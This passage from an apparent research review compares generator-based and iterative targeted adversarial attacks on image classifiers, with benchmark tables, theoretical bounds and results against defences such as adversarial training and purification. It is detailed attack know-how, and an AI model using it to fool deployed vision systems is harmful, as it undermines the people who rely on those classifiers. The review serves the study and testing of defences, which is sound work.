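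The surrogates' update resembles adversarial training, in which a classifier learns from perturbed images. When both surrogates output the target, their discrepancy is close to zero, and it can grow only if at least one of them stops outputting the target. That surrogate learns to resist the generator's current pattern. A pattern that depends on a quirk is probably easy to unlearn, but one that resembles real fire trucks is harder because the surrogate still has to recognise fire trucks in clean photographs.

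### What the bound guarantees

The first step of the proof needs a measure that satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that the distance from victim to target is at most the distance from victim to surrogate plus the distance from surrogate to target. The plain error rate and the $\ell_1$ distance in $\mathcal{L}_d$ both satisfy it, but cross-entropy, which M3D uses for the attack, does not.

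Suppose there are two classes, and the surrogate gives the target class a probability of 0.5 while the victim gives it 0.01. The surrogate's cross-entropy is 0.69 and the distance between the two outputs is 0.98. Their sum, 1.67, is the supposed limit on the victim's cross-entropy, which is actually 4.61.

This gap is easy to repair. The $\ell_1$ distance between a list of probabilities and a certain prediction of the target is $2(1-p_t)$, which is never more than $-2\ln p_t$. Applying the triangle inequality once through each surrogate and averaging the two results gives

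$$2\big(1-p_t^{\,b}\big)\ \le\ \mathcal{L}_a + \sup_{h,h'\in H}\big\|h(x')-h'(x')\big\|_1$$

where $p_t^{\,b}$ is the victim's probability for the target. M3D's losses are therefore a reasonable match for the theory if the victim's error is a distance instead of a cross-entropy. (The paper does not specify whether the surrogates' outputs in $\mathcal{L}_d$ are probabilities or logits. With logits, a similar inequality holds for cross-entropy itself.)

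The largest disagreement is a more serious problem. The bound applies to every victim in $H$, so its right side cannot be lower than the attack's error on the most resistant one. $H$ contains all accurate classifiers, including those trained to resist attacks. M3D reaches the target on under 1% of images with one adversarially trained ResNet-50, so if that model counts as accurate, the bound on the failure rate is at least 99%. This bound also holds for an ordinary victim, but it is too loose to be of much use. A smaller set, such as only ordinarily trained networks, could give a useful bound, but the attacker would have to know that the victim belongs to it.

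Two surrogates of one architecture also cannot estimate the worst case. The disagreement between one pair of models is at most the largest disagreement between any pair in $H$, so M3D minimizes a lower bound on a term for which the guarantee requires an upper bound. For example, two versions of VGG-19 may agree on an image that a ResNet classifies differently.

Zhao and colleagues also treat $\Omega$ as minor. One part of it is small, about 0.01 for 50,000 images at 95% confidence. The rest grows with the ability of the classifiers in $H$ to fit arbitrary labels, which is large for deep networks. The bound is a good reason to make surrogates disagree, but it does not guarantee transfer.

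*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives a later bound that does not rely on the worst case over all accurate classifiers. It treats surrogates and victims as draws from two distributions of models. The expected error on victims is at most the error on the surrogates, plus a penalty for sharp minima and a penalty for the difference between the two distributions. The last penalty is a reason to choose surrogates with varied weaknesses, since these are more likely to cover the victim's.

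This bound also has a practical limit. It builds on PAC-Bayes theory, in which the uncertainty shrinks as the sample grows, and here the sample consists of surrogate models. In the standard formula that Zheng and colleagues start from, the allowance for $n$ samples at confidence $1-\delta$ is at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(n/\delta)}{2(n-1)}}$$

With four surrogates and 95% confidence, this is 0.85, and the error itself ranges only from 0 to 1. Reducing this value to 0.1 would take about 460 surrogates. The attacker also can't measure how far the victims' distribution is from the surrogates'.

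Their attack selects surrogates with different weaknesses and extends RAP, which searches for flat minima, by computing separate noise for each surrogate. They report higher success rates than 23 other attacks and find that flat minima and diverse surrogates both contribute. However, the attack is iterative, so these results are only indirect evidence for training generators on mixed ensembles.

### What M3D gains

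Starting from VGG-19, M3D made ResNet-152 predict the target class on 68.41% of images, compared with 27.18% for TTP. The paper compares M3D only with generators trained against one surrogate, although TTP's ensembles are a harder comparison. The table gives average targeted transfer rates, in per cent, at a perturbation budget of 16, and excludes victim models that belong to the ensembles.

| Surrogate family | TTP, one surrogate | TTP, four surrogates | M3D |
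|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 37.9 | 60.5 | 74.6 |
| DenseNet | 60.4 | 82.8 | 91.9 |
| ResNet | 79.3 | 92.5 | 93.6 |

Training TTP with an ensemble closes more than half of its gap to M3D in each surrogate family, and nearly all of it with ResNets. M3D still leads by 14 points with VGG, where a generator depends most on features specific to its surrogate, and it needs only one set of pretrained weights. Updating the surrogates during training seems to remove some weaknesses that four fixed VGG networks share.

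The ablation used ResNet-50 and shows where the gain comes from by comparing two versions of the method. The first trains both surrogates on clean images without making them differ from each other. The second is the full method.

| Victim | Two trainable surrogates (%) | Full M3D (%) |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 76.86 | 92.41 |
| DenseNet-121 | 85.07 | 94.39 |
| ResNet-152 | 79.51 | 93.85 |
| Wide ResNet-50-2 | 80.19 | 93.87 |
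| ResNet-50 trained on stylised pictures | 31.48 | 65.36 |

Two trainable surrogates gave a success rate only 1 to 7 points higher than one fixed surrogate, which is unsurprising, since the two start as near copies and train on the same images. Adding the discrepancy loss raised the rate by another 9 to 16 points on ordinary victim models and more than doubled it on the stylised model.

Zhao and colleagues added this loss to the generator and the surrogates at the same time, so the ablation does not show which addition matters. The effect more likely comes from training the surrogates with it. The attack loss already trains the generator to make both surrogates give the target a high probability. Once both give it 0.99, their outputs can differ by at most 0.02, so the generator has little to gain from making them agree further. Training the generator with $\mathcal{L}_a$ alone, while the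 surrogates keep maximising $\mathcal{L}_d$, would test this.

M3D also outperformed TTP on Google Cloud Vision. In samples of 100 images per target, M3D succeeded on 24% for grey owl and 37% for goose, while TTP succeeded on 0% and 4%. For bulldog, the rates were 61% and 25%, but an image counted as a success if "dog" appeared anywhere among the service's ten labels. A photograph of another breed could meet that criterion without an attack, and Zhao and colleagues report no rate for clean images.

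### Slightly robust surrogates

If M3D works by making its surrogates resist weak patterns, an attacker might get a similar benefit by starting with a surrogate that already resists them. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) tested this idea with iterative attacks, using as surrogates versions of ResNet-50 adversarially trained with perturbations of different sizes.

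The useful amount of robustness is tiny. The training limit $\epsilon$ applies to the $\ell_2$ norm, the square root of the summed squared changes to the pixel values. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.1 spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image changes each value by 0.07 on the 0–255 scale, whereas the attack may change each value by up to 16.

Springer and colleagues attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one from each class, and used each class as the target once. The attack ran for 300 steps and used momentum, random transformations and the logit loss. The table gives its targeted transfer rates as percentages.

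| Victim | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Trained with $\epsilon = 0.1$ | Trained with $\epsilon = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 40.0 | 78.8 | 62.4 |
| Inception-v3 | 43.6 | 73.1 | 55.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9 | 84.0 | 67.0 |
| ViT | 3.9 | 33.4 | 36.0 |
| CLIP | 0.4 | 11.2 | 26.7 |

For convolutional victims, success peaked at about $\epsilon = 0.1$ and then fell. The transformers, ViT and CLIP, were easier to attack from the more robust surrogate. An attacker who does not know the victim's architecture would have to compromise between the two settings.

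The surrogate mattered more than the loss in some cases. On VGG-16, replacing cross-entropy with the logit loss raised the rate from 9.6% to 40.0%, while keeping cross-entropy and switching to the slightly robust surrogate raised it to 59.4%. The attack still learned about the target only from a class score, which is further evidence that a class-boundary signal can produce good transfer when the surrogate has better features.

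Springer and colleagues attribute the peak to the features each surrogate uses. An ordinary network relies partly on features so fragile that other networks may not have learned them, and making the network slightly robust removes these features. A very robust network also ignores many non-robust features that ordinary victims depend on, so an attack on it leaves those features unchanged. They support this explanation with perturbations that target the features in the layer before the class scores. These features transferred well from slightly robust networks but not from ordinary ones. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* reports a similar pattern on CIFAR-10, where a slightly robust surrogate greatly improved targeted attacks but only slightly improved untargeted ones.

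None of these experiments used a generator, and Springer and colleagues tested neither ensembles nor surrogates other than ResNet-50. The comparisons between GAP, CDA, TTP and M3D all used surrogates without adversarial training, so they do not test whether it would help a generator. Testing this would be simple, because the attacker only has to load different weights into the frozen surrogate. The gain might be smaller than for iterative attacks, since training a generator on many images already discourages some fragile patterns. Measuring the robustness of M3D's surrogates before and after training would also show whether M3D and adversarial training of the surrogate work for the same reason.

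### Regularising the generator itself

Jeong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Black-Box Generative Attacks via Generator Semantic Consistency*, constrain the generator rather than change the surrogate. They found that feature maps in the first two of the generator's six residual blocks preserve the object's outline, while later blocks blur it. They designed their method, SCGA, to keep the early features stable so that later blocks place the perturbation on the object.

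SCGA trains a second copy of the generator, called the teacher, whose weights $\theta'$ are a running average of the ordinary generator's weights $\theta$:

$$\theta' \leftarrow 0.999\,\theta' + 0.001\,\theta$$

Both copies process the same photograph, and an extra loss compares their features in the first two blocks. If $g_\ell$ and $g'_\ell$ are the features of the generator and the teacher in block $\ell$, the loss is

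$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{2} w_\ell\,\max\big(0,\ \tau-\cos(g_\ell,g'_\ell)\big)$$

with learned weights $w_\ell$. With a threshold $\tau$ of 0.6, for example, a similarity of 0.5 contributes 0.1 before weighting, and any similarity above 0.6 contributes nothing. The attacker adds this to the usual attack loss and keeps the teacher as the finished generator, so producing a perturbation takes no longer than before.

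Jeong and colleagues added SCGA to six existing generators and tested them on 21 victims. They measured untargeted success, the share of correctly classified images that a victim assigns to any wrong class after the attack. SCGA raised this share by an average of 8.6 points for CDA, but by only 0.1 for PDCL, whose attack loss already uses CLIP.

The extra loss raised CDA's success by 7 to 42 points on the 11 convolutional victim models, but changed it by about 1 point or less on the other ten, which included six vision transformers. The surrogate was also a convolutional network, so the extra loss did not make CDA's perturbations less dependent on that broad type of model.

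The explanation is also uncertain. Jeong and colleagues measured how much the overlap between the features and the object varies across blocks and argue that less variation means better transfer. SCGA reduced this variation for five of the six generators. For the sixth, LTP, it increased the variation from 2.59 to 2.98, yet LTP had the second-largest gain, at 8.5 points.

The main experiments cover only untargeted attacks, and an earlier version of the paper, *Semantic Structure-Aware Generative Attacks for Enhanced Adversarial Transferability* (Jeong, Yang and colleagues, 2025), describes the framework as untargeted. In a small additional test, adding SCGA to two targeted generators raised the average targeted transfer rate from 61.9% to 70.9% for M3D and from 4.8% to 18.2% for CGNC. This test used VGG surrogates and a single epoch of training.

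One epoch is too short to show whether SCGA improves a fully trained generator. CGNC's rates are far below its published results with other surrogates, and M3D with SCGA still did worse on three of the four victims than M3D trained for ten epochs without it. About a third of M3D's gain also came from one target class, "street sign". Averaging a network's weights often helps early in training, when the weights still change a lot from step to step, so SCGA may only have brought these generators closer to their final performance sooner.

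## What independent tests and defences show

Most transfer rates for generators come from the researchers who designed them. The benchmark that Wang and colleagues published in February 2026 tests TTP, M3D and AIM against the same four convolutional networks, four vision transformers and five defences. It uses 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs, each with an assigned target label, and a perturbation budget of 16/255.

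| Victim | TTP (%) | M3D (%) | AIM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 71.1 | 88.5 | 69.4 |
| VGG-16 | 71.8 | 89.2 | 51.6 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 52.4 | 79.8 | 43.3 |
| Inception-v3 | 32.8 | 59.0 | 15.7 |
| *Average, convolutional* | 57.0 | 79.1 | 45.0 |
| ViT | 8.0 | 32.5 | 12.2 |
| PiT | 12.6 | 35.8 | 12.8 |
| Visformer | 47.8 | 76.4 | 40.4 |
| Swin | 30.5 | 60.5 | 24.6 |
| *Average, transformers* | 24.7 | 51.3 | 22.5 |
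| *Average, all 13 victims* | 29.9 | 46.8 | 23.2 |

M3D has the highest success rate on all eight ordinary classifiers. It leads TTP by an average of 22 points on the convolutional networks and 27 on the transformers, so its advantage extends to a different kind of network. All three generators do much worse on the transformers overall, although Visformer, which combines attention with convolutions, is easier to attack than Inception-v3.

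M3D is also the only one of the three that does not use photographs of the target class to guide the generator. Wang and colleagues nevertheless list using target-class information in the generator among the lessons of their benchmark, citing AIM, which has the lowest average.

In the benchmark, TTP beats AIM on most victims, the reverse of what Li and colleagues reported in the AIM paper. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, they reported success rates on VGG-16 of 75% for AIM and 30% for TTP. In the benchmark, the rates are 52% for AIM and 72% for TTP. This adds to the doubt about the AIM paper's weak TTP results, although the two tests probably used different surrogates.

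### The generators' surrogate

Wang and colleagues say that they use ResNet-50 as the surrogate unless they specify another model. They repeat this when reporting results for most iterative attacks, but not for generators. If the generators had trained against the benchmark's ResNet-50, that model should have assigned the target class to nearly every image, as in the original papers, where TTP and M3D reached 97% and 98% on their ResNet-50 surrogates. In the benchmark they reach only 71% and 89% on it, and both do slightly better on VGG-16.

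A ResNet-50 with different weights could explain this. Wang and colleagues recommend the newer weights from torchvision, a library of pretrained networks, because they were trained with stronger augmentation and are more robust. If the test used them, a generator trained against the older weights would be tested on a model with the same architecture as its surrogate but different weights. The surrogate could also have been a different network. In the original tests by Naseer and colleagues, TTP trained against DenseNet-121 made ResNet-50 predict the target class for 69% of images.

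Each TTP or M3D generator targets one class, but the benchmark's photographs have many different target labels. Covering all of them would take hundreds of generators per method. Wang and colleagues also do not say whether they trained that many or tested the generators on fewer classes.

### Iterative attacks on the same victims

The benchmark includes 300-step iterative attacks, which use ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The next table leaves ResNet-50 out of the first two averages because it is a white-box model for these attacks but probably a black-box model for the generators.

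| Attack | Type | Three convolutional victims (%) | Four transformers (%) | All 13, as published (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2T | Iterative | 82.8 | 73.7 | 56.6 |
| M3D | Generator | 76.0 | 51.3 | 46.8 |
| Everywhere | Iterative | 60.5 | 49.1 | 41.3 |
| CFM | Iterative | 54.7 | 42.4 | 37.7 |
| TTP | Generator | 52.3 | 24.7 | 29.9 |
| AIM | Generator | 36.9 | 22.5 | 23.2 |
| Logit attack | Iterative | 19.6 | 10.8 | 14.8 |

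L2T learns which image transformations to apply during the attack. CFM mixes features from other images into the surrogate's layers, so the perturbation must work despite the interference. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) attacks many small regions of the image at once, which spreads the target pattern across the areas a victim model might rely on.

L2T was designed for untargeted attacks, yet it beats Everywhere on all eight ordinary classifiers. It also beats M3D on six of the seven classifiers on which the two are compared, with an average lead of 22 points on the transformers. If these figures are comparable, L2T, the best iterative attack, overfits its surrogate less than M3D, the best generator.

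Wang and colleagues warn against comparing attacks from different categories in this way, partly because the categories can be combined. For example, an attacker could apply L2T's transformations while training a generator. Wang and colleagues also point out that many recent attacks succeed by computing gradients on several copies of the image at each step, which requires more computation.

The surrogate's weights may matter even more. In the benchmark, the logit attack reaches the target on only 57.2% of images on ResNet-50 itself and 22.8% on VGG-16. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Zeng, Cui and colleagues, 2024) reports 61.9% on VGG-16 for the same loss with a ResNet-50 surrogate. The gap is larger for the self-universality attack of Wei and colleagues, which scores 6.2% on VGG-16 in the benchmark and 64.7% in Zeng and colleagues' tests.

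Newer weights might make ResNet-50 a worse surrogate, or the two groups might have combined the attacks with different transformations. Zeng and colleagues added random resizing, smoothed gradients and momentum to every iterative attack. Either way, the same attack's results can differ tenfold between studies, while L2T's average is only about a fifth higher than M3D's. The benchmark is therefore more reliable for ranking M3D above TTP than for ranking generators against iterative attacks.

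At least one row of the benchmark also looks wrong. OPS, another iterative attack, scores between 36% and 49% on four defences where no other attack in the same comparison exceeds 3%. These scores are similar to the error rates that untargeted attacks cause, so they may include every misclassification, not just those into the target class.

### More steps and a simpler loss

Iterative attacks looked much weaker when researchers introduced TTP. In *On Success and Simplicity*, Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) attribute this partly to earlier studies typically stopping targeted attacks after 20 steps or fewer, which is enough for untargeted attacks but not for targeted ones. They also replaced cross-entropy with the logit loss.

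They tested three common additions to iterative attacks: momentum, smoothed gradients, and random resizing with padding. Only resizing produced substantial targeted transfer by itself. They suggest it works because the attack draws a new transformation at every step, whereas smoothing applies the same kernel each time. Momentum steadies the attack's direction but does not aim it more accurately at the target class.

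Much of the generators' early lead came from weak baselines. In the TTP paper, the momentum attack MIM made DenseNet-121 predict the target class on 3.4% of images, and a version with random resizing reached 15.5%. In tests by Weng and colleagues with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the logit attack reached 31.4% on DenseNet-121 after 20 steps, 64.0% after 100 and 71.8% after 300. On Inception-v3, the rates were 3.1%, 8.6% and 10.9%.

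In these results, transfer was still rising after 300 steps, which counts against the claim that an iterative attack must overfit more because it tunes every pixel to one image and one model. If that tuning were the main problem, running the attack for longer should eventually reduce transfer, as training a classifier for too long can reduce its accuracy on new images. Zhao, Liu and Larson also report that their simple attacks outperform TTP.

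That conclusion depends on having a good surrogate. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, Zeng and colleagues tried five iterative attacks, with and without extra fine-tuning, and none exceeded 20% success on ResNet-50 or DenseNet-121. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, TTP reached 46% on both models and M3D reached about 80%. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the best iterative result was 13%, while C-GSP, the label-conditioned generator, averaged 51% over six victim models in its own paper.

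The victims, targets and versions of VGG differ between these studies, so the exact gaps mean little. But the gaps are too large to dismiss, and they suggest that training across many images helps most when the surrogate's gradients are a poor guide to other models. Iterative attacks are at the smallest disadvantage with ResNet-50, the usual surrogate in comparisons.

### Halving the perturbation budget

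Zeng and colleagues also compared generators with iterative attacks at two budgets. They ran each iterative attack for 160 steps, then fine-tuned the result for ten more. In one middle layer of the surrogate, fine-tuning strengthens features that raise the target's logit and weakens those that support the original class. They averaged the images from the fine-tuning steps, giving more weight to later ones, because the attack tended to circle a flat region of the loss instead of settling at its centre.

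The table gives targeted transfer rates from ResNet-50 as percentages, averaged over ten target classes. SupHigh is an iterative attack that also lowers the scores of all other high-scoring classes.

| Victim | Budget | Logit, fine-tuned | SupHigh, fine-tuned | TTP | C-GSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 8 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 5.7 | 0.4 |
| Inception-v3 | 16 | 23.2 | 24.4 | 39.8 | 30.1 |
| DenseNet-121 | 8 | 44.8 | 48.3 | 38.6 | 8.3 |
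| DenseNet-121 | 16 | 78.8 | 80.5 | 79.5 | 67.5 |
| VGG-16 | 8 | 44.4 | 47.1 | 44.2 | 10.2 |
| VGG-16 | 16 | 75.2 | 77.7 | 75.4 | 57.0 |
| *Average* | 8 | 30.6 | 33.0 | 29.5 | 6.3 |
| *Average* | 16 | 59.1 | 60.9 | 64.9 | 51.5 |

At a budget of 16, TTP and the fine-tuned logit attack are within 1 point of each other on DenseNet-121 and VGG-16. TTP's higher average comes entirely from Inception-v3, where it leads by 17 points. After halving the budget to 8, TTP keeps 45% of its average success, the logit attack keeps 52%, and C-GSP keeps only 12%.

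Zeng and colleagues attribute the generators' losses to their reliance on semantic patterns, which resemble parts of the target class. Such patterns plausibly need more contrast than the finer changes an iterative attack can tailor to one image. If so, the patterns that help a generator's attacks transfer also make them depend on a large perturbation budget.

However, the comparison is not quite even, because an iterative attack optimises for whatever budget it has, while Zeng and colleagues downloaded TTP generators that Naseer and colleagues had already trained. A generator trained at a budget of 8 might learn patterns that still work at low contrast. Training both generators separately at each budget would show how much of the loss comes from this mismatch.

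A better surrogate can also offset some of TTP's advantage on Inception-v3. Zeng and colleagues replaced ResNet-50 with a version that had a little adversarial training. With random target classes, this raised the logit attack's success rate on Inception-v3 from 9.1% to 26.1%, and fine-tuning raised it further to 34.2%. However, the change of surrogate lowered the success rate on VGG-16 from 61.9% to 55.9%.

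### Why adversarially trained models resist

Naseer et al. and Zhao et al. (who developed M3D) both tested their generators on ResNet-50 models trained for robustness in different ways, using an ordinary ResNet-50 as the starting surrogate. In the table, the $\ell_\infty$ limits for adversarial training are for pixel values scaled from 0 to 255, and the $\ell_2$ limit is for pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

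| Training of the victim | TTP, budget 16 (%) | TTP, budget 32 (%) | M3D, budget 16 (%) | M3D, budget 32 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 73.1 | 78.7 | 90.1 | 94.3 |
| Stylised images and photographs | 87.4 | 91.3 | 95.6 | 97.5 |
| Stylised images only | 30.2 | 41.5 | 65.4 | 81.7 |
| Adversarial, $\ell_2$ limit 0.1 | 45.4 | 76.0 | 67.1 | 92.2 |
| Adversarial, l-infinity limit 0.5 | 4.6 | 46.8 | 7.8 | 65.2 |
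| Adversarial, l-infinity limit 1 | 0.6 | 16.4 | 0.9 | 22.8 |

Training against changes of half a brightness level keeps both generators' success rates below 8% at a budget of 16. That budget allows changes to each pixel value up to 32 times as large as those in the training examples, so the training gives no direct guarantee at that size.

Adversarial training looks for the worst small change to each training image and teaches the classifier to label the result correctly:

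$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon_{\mathrm{train}}} \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

The classifier has to give up non-robust features, so a perturbation that relies on them loses much of its effect.

A linear approximation shows why a model can resist transferred perturbations far larger than its training limit. Let $g$ be the gradient of the logit difference, target minus true class. The worst perturbation of size $\epsilon$ raises this difference by $\epsilon\|g\|_1$, where $\|g\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of $g$'s entries. A perturbation made on another model raises it by only a share $c$ of that amount, $c\,\epsilon\,\|g\|_1$.

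Suppose the true class leads by 4 logits and the transferred perturbation achieves 5% of the worst-case increase in the logit difference. If $\|g\|_1$ is 40 per brightness level in an ordinary victim, a budget of 16 raises the difference by 0.05 × 16 × 40 = 32, well above the 4 needed. If adversarial training has reduced $\|g\|_1$ to 4, the same budget raises it by only 3.2 and the attack fails, but a budget of 32 raises it by 6.4 and the attack succeeds. A white-box attacker who achieved the full worst case would gain 64 at a budget of 16, so the robust model is still vulnerable to someone with its weights.

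The published rates are consistent with this. Doubling the budget raises TTP's success rate tenfold on the model with a training limit of 0.5. So, as with GAP, much of the failure at 16 is due to weak perturbations rather than overfitting. The surrogate still matters, since TTP trained against four ResNets reaches 14.2% on the same model at a budget of 16, almost twice M3D's rate. M3D does better on the AugMix model and both stylised models.

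In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the adversarially trained victim model assigns the target class to at most 0.2% of images for each of the three generators. If they used all 1,000 photographs, that is at most two images, and random guessing would give about one. Results on this model therefore can't be used to tell a good targeted attack from a bad one.

Its resistance probably comes with lower accuracy on unattacked images. In the benchmark's untargeted tests, it misclassifies 39.7% of images after a plain iterative attack and 41.1% after LTP, a generator that misleads VGG-16 on 99.8% of images. Because the error rates are nearly the same after such different attacks, many of the errors probably occur without any attack.

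### Purification, compression and stylised images

The benchmark includes three purifiers, which try to remove the perturbation from an image before an ordinary classifier receives it. HGD and the Neural Representation Purifier (NRP) are networks trained to do this, while DiffPure adds noise and then uses a diffusion model to remove both the noise and the perturbation. A fourth defence, randomised smoothing, classifies noisy copies of the image and chooses the most common label.

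| Defence | TTP (%) | M3D (%) | AIM (%) | L2T (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HGD | 57.8 | 80.2 | 30.3 | 86.8 |
| NRP | 1.8 | 3.5 | 0.4 | 2.7 |
| DiffPure | 1.5 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 2.9 |
| Randomised smoothing | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

HGD gives little protection, since M3D and L2T do about as well against it as against ordinary convolutional networks. This is possibly because a cleaning network trained on examples of certain attacks does not recognise the broader patterns these methods produce. NRP and DiffPure stop nearly all the targeted attacks.

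But an image can still be misclassified after purification stops the attacker from controlling its label, so a low targeted success rate does not mean that the classifier has recovered the correct label. In the untargeted tests, DiffPure's classifier misclassifies 32.5% of images from CDA, compared with 8.7% of those from the plain iterative attack.

Naseer and colleagues had concluded that TTP breaks NRP, a defence they had developed. They placed NRP in front of VGG-19 and DenseNet-121 and found that it resisted TTP better than JPEG compression did at a budget of 16, but failed quickly at larger budgets. The low rate in the benchmark is consistent with NRP's resistance at a budget of 16. As with adversarial training, testing at a single budget can make the defence look more secure than it is.

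JPEG compression at a quality of 50 was the least effective of the four input defences tested. It mainly discards fine detail, and TTP's blur already makes the generator rely less on the finest detail, so compression has less to remove. A version of JPEG adapted to neural networks did somewhat better. A median blur, which replaces each value with the middle value of the 5 by 5 square around it, was the most effective at a budget of 32, but it also greatly reduced accuracy on clean images.

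Training on stylised images protects a classifier in another way. These images keep the shapes in a photograph but replace its textures with those of paintings, so the classifier has to rely more on shape. At a perturbation budget of 16, this training limits TTP's success rate to 30%, and doubling the budget adds only 11 points. A stronger perturbation seems to help little because it still contains the wrong features for this classifier.

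M3D reaches 65% on the same victim, so some of the mismatch is specific to how TTP uses its surrogate. Adding ordinary photographs to the stylised training set removes almost all of the protection, with TTP reaching 87% and M3D 96%. The classifier can presumably use texture again once the training images contain it.

None of the generators in these tests was adapted to the defence. An attacker who knew about a purifier could include it in the training loop or train through an approximation of it. The results measure how well existing perturbations survive an unexpected defence, so they are useful for studying transfer but are weaker evidence of security against a determined attacker.

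### What a fair test would control

A fair comparison of overfitting would use the same saved copy of the surrogate's weights for every attack. The logit attack's results of 23% and 62% on VGG-16 suggest that naming only the architecture, "ResNet-50", is not enough. Reporting each attack's success on that exact surrogate would also reveal an attack that has not converged or a generator trained against different weights. M3D changes its surrogates during training, but it could start from the same copy.

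Comparisons should also use the same target classes, and many of them. With the same surrogate and fine-tuning method, the logit attack of Zeng and colleagues succeeded against VGG-16 on 69.3% of images with random targets and 75.2% with TTP's ten targets. This difference of about six points is as large as some claimed improvements of one method over another.

A generator learns from training photographs that a simple iterative attack doesn't use. To test whether the generator itself reduces overfitting, researchers could give both attacks the same photographs. For example, the iterative attack could alter an image to bring the surrogate's outputs closer to its outputs for real images of the target class. Researchers could separately test the value of the target photographs by comparing generators trained on the same source images with different losses.

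Researchers need a common unit for computation, such as the number of images passed through the surrogate, including any extra copies at each step. They could plot success against total passes for several numbers of test images, since the computation used to train a generator is spread over all of them. They should also run each attack until its transfer rate levels off, because Zhao, Liu and Larson found that comparing unfinished attacks can be misleading.

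Wang and colleagues recommend saving perturbed images as PNG or JPG files before testing them. Standard image files store pixel values as whole numbers, so a computed value of 121.4 becomes 121. Every attack has to use the same format, because PNG preserves the rounded values while JPG compression changes them again. Testing each attack at perturbation budgets of 8, 16 and 32 would help separate weak perturbations from those that work only on the surrogate.

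Each victim model should differ from the surrogate in only one respect. The first could have the same architecture and training images but different random starting weights, and the second could have a different architecture trained on the same images. The third could have the same architecture and classes but be trained on a separate collection of photographs. The main comparisons omit this third kind of victim, although Gonçalves and colleagues found much lower transfer to models trained on other data sets. The drop in success on each victim would show how much the attack depends on the surrogate's particular weights, architecture or training data.
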